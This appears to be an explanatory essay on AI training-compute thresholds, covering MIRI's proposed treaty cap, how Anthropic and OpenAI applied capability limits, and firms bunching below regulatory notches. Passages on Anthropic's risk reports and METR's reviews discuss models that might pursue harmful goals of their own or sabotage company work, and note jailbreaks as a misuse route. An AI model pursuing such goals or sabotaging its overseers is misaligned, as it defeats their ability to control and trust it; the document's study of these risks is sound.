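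Improvements in training efficiency are a reason to set the threshold even lower. By one estimate that MIRI cites, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year, and MIRI thinks recent progress is faster. If the treaty takes effect after one or two years, as MIRI imagines, a model trained with 10^24 operations would by then match one trained with 3 to 9 × 10^24 at the time of writing, even at the threefold rate. That is roughly the scale of DeepSeek-R1 or above. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training. Without that restriction, if the threefold rate continued, 10^24 operations would achieve after a little over four years what 10^26 had achieved when the treaty began.

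Small training runs are hard to monitor, which is a reason to set a higher limit. The draft would require every cluster of more than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. (The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) A cluster of 16 would need two years to reach 10^24 operations, but someone might secretly run a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten find that data centres are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100s if nobody disguises them, and much harder to find below that size. At the speed MIRI assumes, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach 10^24 operations in 12 days, while even 10,000 would need more than three years to reach 10^27.

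MIRI acknowledges the problem but gives it little weight. This is more reasonable than it first appears, because a developer can break the cap without reaching the danger point. If danger begins at 10^27 FLOP, someone cheating with 1,000 H100s would need 32 years to reach it, whatever limit the treaty sets. If danger begins near 10^24 FLOP, small hidden clusters are a serious threat, but raising the legal limit would not remove it.

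MIRI also says that its researchers "aren't tied to these specific thresholds". They expect negotiators to revisit the numbers, and the draft has a procedure for changing them. They argue more for a limit well below the frontier than for the exact figure of 10^24.

### Old models would stay legal

People could keep using any model that existed before the treaty, however much compute it took to train. Governments could not recall many of these models because developers have published them for anyone to download. The treaty would instead limit further training of old models to 10^23 operations.

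Under this rule, a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations before the treaty would stay legal, while a much weaker one trained afterwards with 2 × 10^24 would be banned. The difference makes sense if people have already used the old model without disaster and the main risk comes from new training, but that assumption gets weaker with every year of delay. A treaty that took effect today would let companies use Claude Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic restricted access to it partly because of its hacking skills. Scher and colleagues themselves argue for stopping before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run.

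### An illustrative calculation

The case for caution can be put into numbers. The inputs below are invented for illustration, and none of the proposals uses this calculation.

Let x be the base-10 logarithm of the cap, so that x = 24 means 10^24 operations. Suppose that danger begins at a single unknown point, that passing it causes a catastrophe, and that somebody will train right up to the cap. F(x) is the probability that the danger point lies below the cap, and f(x) is the density of that belief, or how much probability each extra order of magnitude adds near x. A catastrophe costs L, and each order of magnitude of permitted compute brings a benefit b. The expected value of a cap is then

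V(x) = b·x − L·F(x)

Raising the cap a little is worthwhile while the extra benefit exceeds the extra expected loss. The best cap is where the two are equal:

L·f(x) = b

The ban has to be set on the lower side of the bell curve, where each further step is riskier than the last. The equation also holds at a point on the upper side, but stopping there would be too late to avoid most of the risk.

If belief follows a normal curve with its centre at m and a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, the solution is

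x = m − 1.5 × √(2 ln(L / 3.76b))

where 3.76 is 1.5 × √(2π). A ratio L/b of 10 means that a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as giving up one order of magnitude of compute.

| Centre of belief about where danger begins | L/b | Best cap | Chance that danger begins below the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 10 | 10^24.9 | 8% |
| 10^27 | 100 | 10^23.2 | 0.5% |
| 10^29 | 10 | 10^26.9 | 8% |
| 10^29 | 100 | 10^25.2 | 0.5% |

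Two careful people could therefore arrive at 10^24 and 10^27. Someone who centres the danger on 10^27 and puts L/b at 28 gets 10^24. Someone who centres it on 10^29 and puts L/b at 10 gets almost 10^27. Their numbers differ because they disagree about how AI works and what is at stake. This doesn't prove that the treaties' thresholds were chosen this way, and Aguirre's footnote suggests that he reasoned differently.

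The calculation also supports MIRI's point that greater uncertainty about the danger point calls for a lower cap. With the centre at 10^27 and L/b at 100, doubling the standard deviation from one order of magnitude to two lowers the best cap from 10^24.3 to 10^22.1. If efficiency triples each year, the whole curve moves down by almost half an order of magnitude annually, so a treaty that takes effect in two years should set its cap at about one-ninth the level of one that takes effect now.

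The exact figure matters much less. In the table's first row, setting the cap at twice or half the best level loses only about 4% of b, while setting it at 10^27 loses about fifty times as much. Someone with those beliefs would not need to defend a cap of 10^24 against a proposal for 2 × 10^24, but would need to defend it against a proposal for 10^27.

### Are the inputs only guesses?

Nobody has measured L/b, and people who think of the loss as human extinction might put the ratio at a million. The formula then gives a cap of about 10^19.5 FLOP, which a single H100 would reach in nine hours. That result depends on the far tail of the bell curve, where people have the least evidence for their beliefs. Readers can use the calculation to see which disagreements lead to which caps, but not to establish that any particular cap is right.

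Past training runs give some evidence about the danger point. xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 operations, by Epoch AI's estimate, and did not get a superintelligence. A curve centred on 10^27 has 42% of its probability below Grok 4's total. Anyone who started with that curve should now discard most of that 42%, at least for models trained with xAI's methods, which raises the best cap. A smaller run could still be dangerous, but only if methods improve.

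MIRI's cap is 500 times lower than Grok 4's training compute, so improvements would have to make up that whole gap. Threefold gains each year for two years would make up a factor of nine. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Two years of ordinary progress and two more leaps of that size would multiply to about 470. The cap is therefore very cautious for a treaty that takes effect soon, but easier to defend for one meant to last for decades, during which some researchers would probably break the rules.

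### What a low cap would cost

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up beneficial AI, end the American lead in the technology and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They try to limit the damage by letting the treaty's technical body exempt larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. Many specialised systems wouldn't need an exemption. By Aguirre's figures, DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, or roughly 2 × 10^20 operations, which is below even the level at which MIRI's monitoring begins. The treaty would mainly hold back new general-purpose models.

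Aguirre argues that waiting is much safer than rushing, because almost everyone can still enjoy the benefits of superintelligence later if people learn to build it safely. He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". Patients who die in the meantime would never receive the benefit. Giving that loss more weight means using a higher b in the calculation, which raises the best cap.

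### Could governments agree to it?

A ban at 10^24 FLOP would apply at a tenth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Governments would have to forbid training that their own laws treat as fairly ordinary. Scher and colleagues reply that arms treaties have also set limits below existing levels, as when the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made navies scrap dozens of large warships. They accept that the political will does not exist yet, and propose working up to the ban in stages, starting with transparency about chips and research.

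Political support for some kind of slowdown has grown since then. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). Supporting the development of such tools is a much weaker position than supporting a ban at 10^24.

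Governments could avoid having to guess the danger point by instead capping the share of its computing power that a company may spend on making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes such a cap, with independent auditors checking companies' accounts. It roughly estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Critics could ask why the cap should be 15% and not 20%, but it would change present practice less than a ban because companies could keep training large models. Larsen and Dean think one year would probably not be enough, and they want governments to use it to set up a more durable regime. One of the two regimes they suggest is MIRI's treaty, so negotiators might still have to choose a threshold for training.

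## What have AI companies done when a model came close to a capability limit?

Most public records of models close to a capability threshold come from AI companies, which set these thresholds in voluntary safety policies. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policies mostly consist of promises to put stronger safeguards in place if a model can do some dangerous thing. Each company sets its own thresholds, tests its own models and decides whether they have crossed a threshold.

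### Claude Opus 4 and the weapons limit

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), once a model could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In early 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below this limit not to need the ASL-3 safeguards, although the model had improved somewhat on tests that stand in for weapons work.

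Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released that May, was harder to classify. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes it as clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of those tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model thought its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 was past the limit, but it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution and said it might remove them later. It did not apply them to Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, because it found that Sonnet 4's gains did not approach the limit.

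Anthropic could decide on safeguards for Opus 4 without settling whether the model was past the limit. According to its announcement, its policy also required the stronger safeguards for any model that it had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" the limit. This put the burden of doubt on the company, in a similar way to a legal presumption. Under this rule, the company doesn't have to find the exact point at which help becomes "significant", but the rule creates a second boundary, "sufficiently far", that is as vague as the first.

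Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it had tested and the danger point. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer it needed.

Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate AI models that read users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous biology content. The classifiers needed only a moderate amount of extra computing. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft.

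In the same month, however, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new version excluded protection against all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that a weapons disaster would probably require many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its restrictions) than through theft by one of a few capable employees. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic made the standard easier to meet just before applying it for the first time.

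### ChatGPT agent and the sum of small steps

OpenAI faced a similar case two months later with ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI's safety policy classes a model as High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) admits that the company had no "definitive evidence" of this, and the test results were mixed:

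- On 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, the agent did no better than earlier models, although even the older GPT-4o beat the average human score of 40%.
- On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored higher than any other model tested but lower than the median PhD scientist.
- On ten very hard questions that depend on finding obscure papers, it got four right, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.
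- Seven biosecurity experts thought it could substantially help graduate students with laboratory experience, but some of its mistakes could have set back a semi-experienced attacker by months.

OpenAI classed the agent as High anyway. Its earlier models had already been "on the cusp", and it reasoned that recent improvements might each look minor but could together take a model across the threshold. This reasoning avoids the problem in Raffman's account of the sorites, in which a safety board that compares each new system only with the previous one never finds a difference.

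The reasoning explains why OpenAI had to start classing models as High at some point, but not why it started with ChatGPT agent instead of o3. Given the four theories of vagueness, nobody should expect a precise reason. OpenAI chose one permissible starting point and kept to it, later classing gpt-5-thinking as High in almost the same words it had used for ChatGPT agent. In *Risky Business*, the biosecurity organisation NTI praised the company for acting before it had definitive evidence.

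### Asking the staff

Anthropic's limit on AI research was much harder to apply. From March 2025 it covered any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed that limit, Anthropic had to identify the main ways the model might pursue harmful goals of its own and show how the company had reduced the danger.

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests, so the tests could no longer show that it was below the limit. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the other five and concluded that they had been thinking of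 an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the limit.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found several faults in the survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant any chance below 50%, so Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result if all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%. One table in the questionnaire covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk, and one of them never directly answered the question. METR also doubted that staff can judge how much AI helps them, because it had found such estimates unreliable in its own experiments.

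METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating an important field of science. Anthropic was therefore probably right about Opus 4.6, but its survey could not have established that.

Anthropic (2026) conceded part of this in its policy's change log, writing that ruling out the limit was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". A similar doubt had been enough to trigger the stronger safeguards for Opus 4, but the company ruled that Opus 4.6 was below the limit. The practical difference was smaller than the difference in the rulings, because Anthropic still published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly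 more capable than Opus 4.5.

### The zone of ambiguity

Two weeks after that ruling, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. It had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, Anthropic (2026) found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Models had clearly approached some of them, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed them.

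Biology was its main example of this "zone of ambiguity". The models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, and the results were ambiguous too. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, so a regulator who insisted on them would always be ruling on an outdated model.

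Anthropic had decided what to do with its own models as a precaution, but "we could not rule it out" was a weak argument for asking anyone else to change what they were doing.

Anthropic also said it rewrote the policy because the political climate had turned against regulation and because the policy's higher levels might require safeguards that no company could build alone. It cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model against the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

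Anthropic's old policy committed it not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and makes no unconditional promise to follow those recommendations if others don't. Anthropic still promises to delay a model that crosses the AI-research limit if the company has a clear lead over its competitors, or if every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. It doesn't promise a delay if some competitors are close behind with weak safeguards, which is when the commercial pressure to continue would be greatest.

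### What counts as crossing the AI-research limit?

Anthropic has also reworded the AI-research limit four times since introducing it.

| Date | What would cross the limit |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Either of two things: fully automating entry-level research, or dramatically accelerating progress |
| February 2026 | Fitting two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one |
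| April 2026 | The same, with a clarification that this means progress in AI's overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | The same, but only if progress as a whole has sped up |

Anthropic had found it hard to rule out that a model had crossed the entry-level limit, and has since removed that limit. The current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), uses a different one, which a model crosses if it could replace the company's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost. The limit also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

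Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much compute and their methods become three times as efficient, which together have the effect of a ninefold increase in compute. Two such years would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so progress has doubled in speed if that increase happens in one year.

The arithmetic in Anthropic's limit is exact, but its inputs are estimates. Someone applying the limit has to combine many measures of capability, estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, and then decide how much of the difference is due to automation. For example, METR's time horizons now double nearly twice as fast as they used to, but they are only one measure, and the change may be due more to reasoning models than to AI doing research.

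The July revision dealt with the case where AI tools greatly speed up research but something else slows it down. If the tools double the pace of progress while a chip shortage halves it, overall progress is no faster than before, and Anthropic decided that the limit would not have been crossed. It reasoned that the limit is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady trend gives no strong reason to expect. But if the shortage ended, progress would immediately double in speed, and the company would learn only then that its models had been capable of this for some time. Anthropic admits in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

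METR had raised a related worry in May that progress could accelerate enormously before AI met the test of full automation, if AI ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research. The doubling test covers that case, but it may give little warning. A company that waited to observe a full year of doubled progress would already have made two years' worth, although the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects.

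### The models of July 2026

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, assessed the models the company had on 15 July, a week after the latest rewording took effect. The most capable was an internal model called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company did not plan to release it, but saw signs that its models were accelerating AI research. Keeping a model private does little to reduce that risk, which comes from using AI inside the company. Anthropic concluded that progress had not doubled, but acknowledged in a passage quoted by SiliconANGLE that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before.

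METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) accepted that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It disagreed about the limit, however, and found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgments are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

Outsiders cannot check which side was right about the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it.

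The August report also raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue harmful goals of their own, from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was that "low" was correct. But they credited this mainly to the limits of what the models could do, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. If they are right, the risk could rise as models become more capable. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

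METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing such criticism to appear, but a regulator could not rely on a reviewer whom the company can silence.

### Precaution or retreat?

In less than two years, Anthropic went from judging that a model was clearly below a limit, to being unable to rule out that a model had crossed one, to disagreeing with an outside evaluator about whether its models had. One can read this as a success for precaution, because in both biology cases the company put stronger safeguards on a model that nobody had shown to be past the limit. Neither company used the vagueness of words like "significantly" and "meaningfully" as an excuse to wait.

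The other reading is that the limits did not hold once complying with them became burdensome. Anthropic dropped the entry-level research limit soon after it became hard to rule out, and narrowed its replacement a week before it assessed its models. It also made its strongest promise depend on what competitors do. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to modify any threshold that a model has technically crossed if crossing it seems harmless, and argues that they should honour such thresholds anyway. GovAI is more lenient about the rewrite, because it thinks a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow.

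Each reading fits a different set of cases, and the difference probably depends largely on how demanding the safeguards are. In biology, a mistaken precaution meant that Anthropic and OpenAI used some extra computing and wrongly blocked some questions. If Anthropic had applied the same rule to AI research, being unable to rule out the capability might have obliged it either to stop or to build security that RAND considers impossible today. The published documents do not show that commercial pressure changed any particular ruling, and METR agreed each time that the risk was low. But Anthropic names competition as a reason for the new policy, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

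A limit that bound every developer would remove that argument, but it would still be difficult to tell whether a model had crossed the limit. Anthropic's current policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Those third parties would face the same ambiguous evidence, but would have less to gain from ruling that the model was below the limit.

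## How do companies behave just below a regulatory limit?

A company that knows exactly where a limit lies can stop just short of it. Economists have mostly studied this in tax and labour law, where enough people and firms are near each limit to measure the behaviour.

### Notches in Pakistan's income tax

A notch is a threshold at which a cost or duty jumps. At a kink, only the rate on each further unit changes. Most income taxes have kinks. Someone who enters a higher bracket pays the higher rate only on income above the threshold, so earning one more dollar never leaves them poorer.

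*Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) describes an income tax in Pakistan that applied each bracket's rate to a person's whole income. For the self-employed, the rate rose by 2.5 percentage points at 300,000 rupees a year, so earning one more rupee at that point added about 7,500 rupees in tax. Someone who earned 305,000 rupees could have taken home more by working less.

Kleven and Waseem had every personal income tax return filed for 2006 to 2008, about a million a year. They wanted to measure bunching, the surplus of people just below each notch. To do that, they needed to know how many people would have been there without the notch. They sorted taxpayers into bands 100 rupees wide, set aside the bands near each notch, and fitted a smooth curve to the rest:

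C = b₀ + b₁z + b₂z² + … + b₉z⁹

where z is the income in a band, C is the predicted number of taxpayers in it, and the b's are constants chosen to fit the data. The curve bridges the bands they had set aside. Bunching is the number of actual taxpayers above the curve's prediction just below the notch, and the missing taxpayers just above the notch are the shortfall.

Nearly 60% of the self-employed reported income in whole thousands, and the notches were also at round numbers, so some of the surplus at 300,000 was just rounding. Kleven and Waseem therefore separately analysed the people who didn't round. For the full sample, they estimated the effect of rounding from the clustering at round numbers without a notch, such as 250,000.

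Among people who didn't round, the surplus below the notches was 16 to 44 times the number the curve predicted for a single band. Those who responded to the notches hit the cutoff precisely, but between 50% and 80% of the self-employed who should have moved below a notch had not. Among wage earners, who have less control over their reported income, about 90% had not. People with more experience of filing returns made this mistake less often, which suggests that many of the others didn't understand the tax.

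A 2008 reform let wage earners choose a schedule that in effect replaced each notch with two kinks. The bunching at the old notches disappeared, and any surplus at the kinks was small and could have been chance.

### France's fiftieth employee

French firms take on several duties when they reach 50 employees. They must create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, set up a health and safety committee, and report their labour contracts to the government every month. Dismissing ten or more people at once also becomes more expensive.

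Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, examined about 200,000 manufacturing firms. In most countries, the number of firms with n employees falls steadily as n rises, in proportion to n^−β. French firms follow this pattern, with β at about 1.8, until they approach the regulatory limit at 50 employees. More firms than the pattern predicts have about 46 to 49 employees. The number drops sharply at 50 and stays below the predicted level until about 59. The pattern then resumes at a lower level.

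That lower level shows that the duties affect large firms as well. Garicano and colleagues estimate that the duties work like a 2.3% tax on labour, whereas a fixed cost would hardly affect a firm with 500 employees. They also estimate that hiring the fiftieth employee adds costs equal to only about a fifth of one average worker's wages, and that each further hire adds more. That modest jump was enough to produce a visible bulge.

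Firms also stayed just below the limit. About 12% of firms with 49 employees had 49 again the next year, compared with 4% of those with 47. The firms clustered just below the limit were unusually productive for their size, presumably because some of them would otherwise have grown. Comparing firms with 49 employees to firms with 51 would therefore be a poor way to measure the effect of the duties.

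### What a notch would do to AI training

Suppose every tenfold increase in training compute is worth €20 million to a developer, after it has paid for the training, and that crossing a legal limit brings duties that cost K million. A run r times as large as the limit is worth more than a run at the limit only if

20 × log₁₀(r) > K, or r > 10^(K/20)

If crossing the limit triggers duties that cost €2 million, a training run between 1 and 1.26 times the limit is less profitable than one at the limit. A developer with enough chips for 1.2 times the limit would stop at the limit, giving up €1.6 million of value to save €2 million. A developer with enough chips for 1.5 times the limit would use them all, because the extra compute is worth €3.5 million.

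| Cost of crossing | Smallest run that pays, as a multiple of the limit | Time for training compute to grow that much, at 4.1-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| €1 million | 1.12 | 1 month |
| €2 million | 1.26 | 2 months |
| €5 million | 1.8 | 5 months |
| €10 million | 3.2 | 10 months |
| €20 million | 10 | 20 months |

Doubling the cost of the duties squares the ratio between the top of the gap and the limit, so heavy duties open a much wider gap than light ones. The gap also depends on the developer. If a frontier company values a tenfold increase in compute at €200 million, duties costing €2 million only make it unprofitable to exceed the limit by less than 2%. Most of the developers who stay just below the limit would therefore be smaller ones, or ones whose products gain little from extra compute.

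If the law bans training runs above the limit, the gap above it has no upper end for developers who obey. A developer with enough chips for a run a hundred times the limit loses €40 million by obeying. Avoiding duties saves a developer at most the €2 million they cost, but the gain from breaking a ban grows with the size of the run the developer wanted to do. Inspectors who enforce a duty should look for models trimmed to fit just under the limit, while inspectors who enforce a ban also have to look for hidden runs many times larger. A ban backed only by a fine is really another notch, because a developer can still cross the limit and pay. An expected fine of €20 million would not deter this developer from any run more than ten times the limit.

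### Chips built to fit the rules

The clearest case in AI is Nvidia's response when the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The main limit applied only to chips with both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with an exchange speed of exactly 600 GB/s. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 GB/s. It then reduced the exchange speed of its newer H100 in the same way and sold that version as the H800.

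The H800's slower links made it less useful for training one model on thousands of chips, but they did not keep Chinese developers away from the frontier. DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train V3, the base model for DeepSeek-R1.

A year later, the US government redrew the limits in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November. The new limits were based on total processing performance (TPP) and performance per square millimetre of chip, rather than on the speed of the links. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The A800 and H800 were now over the TPP limit of 4,800. For many chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800, exporters could notify the government and ship if it did not object.

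Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, which is 1.3% below the bottom of the notification band. The band had added a second threshold to the rules, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just under it. The H20 calculated much more slowly than the H100 but had faster memory, which matters a great deal for running a model after training. The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

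The current limits are much higher and would be harder to design a chip around. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. It gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. AMD's published speeds imply a TPP of about 20,900 for the MI325X, so this time officials seem to have set the limit to fit the chip.

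A manufacturer can't respond with a new chip at 20,999, because the rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Exporters must also explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples. Chips below the limit don't get automatic approval either. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Bureau had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell them.

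Nvidia has since stopped shipping these chips to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the halt in November 2026 without giving a reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of the chips there in the previous quarter. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Beijing had restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. For now, Chinese policy may limit these sales more than the American thresholds do.

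Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H200s. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, and at the speed MIRI's researchers assume for an H100, 760 chips would perform 10^25 operations in about five months.

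The rule counts linked data centres as one to stop operators from staying below 12 million by dividing their chips among several sites. Bunching just below a limit usually begins with lawful advice like that in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients published the same day as the rule. The note advised operators with several sites to work out whether the government would add them together. It also suggested considering whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

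### Do AI developers stop short of 10^25?

Outsiders cannot tell from the published figures whether developers already keep models below 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's list of large models, which runs to mid-2025, puts 31 between those two figures. If they were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about three would fall between 1 and 1.26 times the European limit. Even if no developer cared about the limit, there would be a 5% chance of finding none in that range. If only a minority of developers responded to the limit, as with the self-employed in Pakistan, the expected number would drop from three to about two, which is too small a change to detect.

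Epoch AI's list has six models with estimated training compute between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so it shows no gap just above the EU's limit. This is weak evidence that developers ignore the limit, because the EU's duties for such models began only in August 2025, after the list ends.

The estimates are also too rough to reveal a bulge like the French one. Garicano and colleagues found that if data on firm size had typical errors of about 65%, the effect of the limit would be almost impossible to see. Many of Epoch AI's figures are less accurate than that. Erben and colleagues found that among the developers of reasoning models, only DeepSeek had published detailed information about its training methods or how it divided up its compute.

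A developer may be able to stay under a limit by counting operations differently instead of training a smaller model. Pakistan taxed people at higher rates than wage earners if more than half of their income came from self-employment. Kleven and Waseem found a surplus of people whose self-employment share was just under half, which suggests that some had reclassified income as wages. An AI developer close to 10^25 operations could similarly argue that the total should exclude some of the computing used to produce its training data.

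Even fewer companies are near the $500 million revenue limit in California and New York, and there is less reason to expect companies to bunch just below it. A company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would usually have to turn customers away to stay under the limit, and would lose far more money than it would save by not having to publish safety plans and report incidents.

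### When bunching is a problem

If a treaty banned training above 10^24 operations because larger models might be dangerous, many models trained with 0.99 × 10^24 operations would be a sign that the ban was working. Their developers would have obeyed the limit, just as a driver who does 49 in a 50 zone has obeyed the law. Critics who call this gaming the rules are asking developers to obey a lower limit than the treaty sets.

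The case is less clear when a limit only triggers duties. The EU wants developers to assess the largest models for serious risks, not to make models smaller. If a developer cuts a planned training run from 1.2 to 0.99 × 10^25 floating-point operations, the model is nearly as capable, but the law no longer presumes that it needs such an assessment. However, lawmakers had already accepted that models at 0.99 × 10^25 could go without one. If that decision was sound, it is also sound for a model that was originally planned to be slightly larger.

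This defence fails if a developer can lower the number without lowering the danger. Chinese buyers of the H800 got slower links between chips but could still train a model near the frontier. An AI developer could stay below 10^25 operations in training and let the finished model spend much longer on each problem, or train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Bunching of this kind supports the wrong-measure objection, and moving the limit up or down would not fix it. Regulators who find a cluster of models just below a limit should therefore test some of them against models above it. Clearly weaker results would suggest that the developers gave up capability to stay exempt, while equal results would suggest that the limit is based on the wrong measure.

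A noticeable cluster of firms just below a limit can also make a law look more wasteful than it is. Garicano and colleagues estimate that the French rules cost 3.4% of GDP, mostly through compliance costs and through unemployment, which arises because French wages cannot fall far enough to offset the burden. They estimate that if wages were fully flexible, the output lost because firms were the wrong size would be only 0.02% of GDP.

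Regulators can use bunching to estimate what firms think a duty costs. In the AI example, the gap ends at 1.26 times the limit because the duties cost a tenth of what a tenfold increase in compute is worth. If the Commission found from developers' records that hardly anyone trained models using between 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, it could infer that its duties cost nearly half the value of a tenfold increase, without relying on companies' public statements about the burden.

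## Can a threshold create a presumption that a developer may rebut?

If a threshold only creates a presumption, a developer that crosses it may be able to avoid the attached duties by arguing that its model is not the kind the law was meant to cover.

Under a conclusive trigger, the measurement settles the matter, as it does under a per se drink-driving law. Under a rebuttable presumption, the law draws a conclusion from the measurement unless the affected party proves otherwise, as Arizona once let drivers do. Crossing the threshold means that party must produce evidence and loses if the evidence is inconclusive, but it does not establish that the party is dangerous.

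Suppose tests can't show whether a model is as capable as the best on the market. If its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, the developer owes the EU's safety duties because it can't prove that the model is less capable. If it used fewer, the duties don't apply because the regulator can't prove that the model is as capable. When the evidence is clear either way, the number of operations should not affect the outcome.

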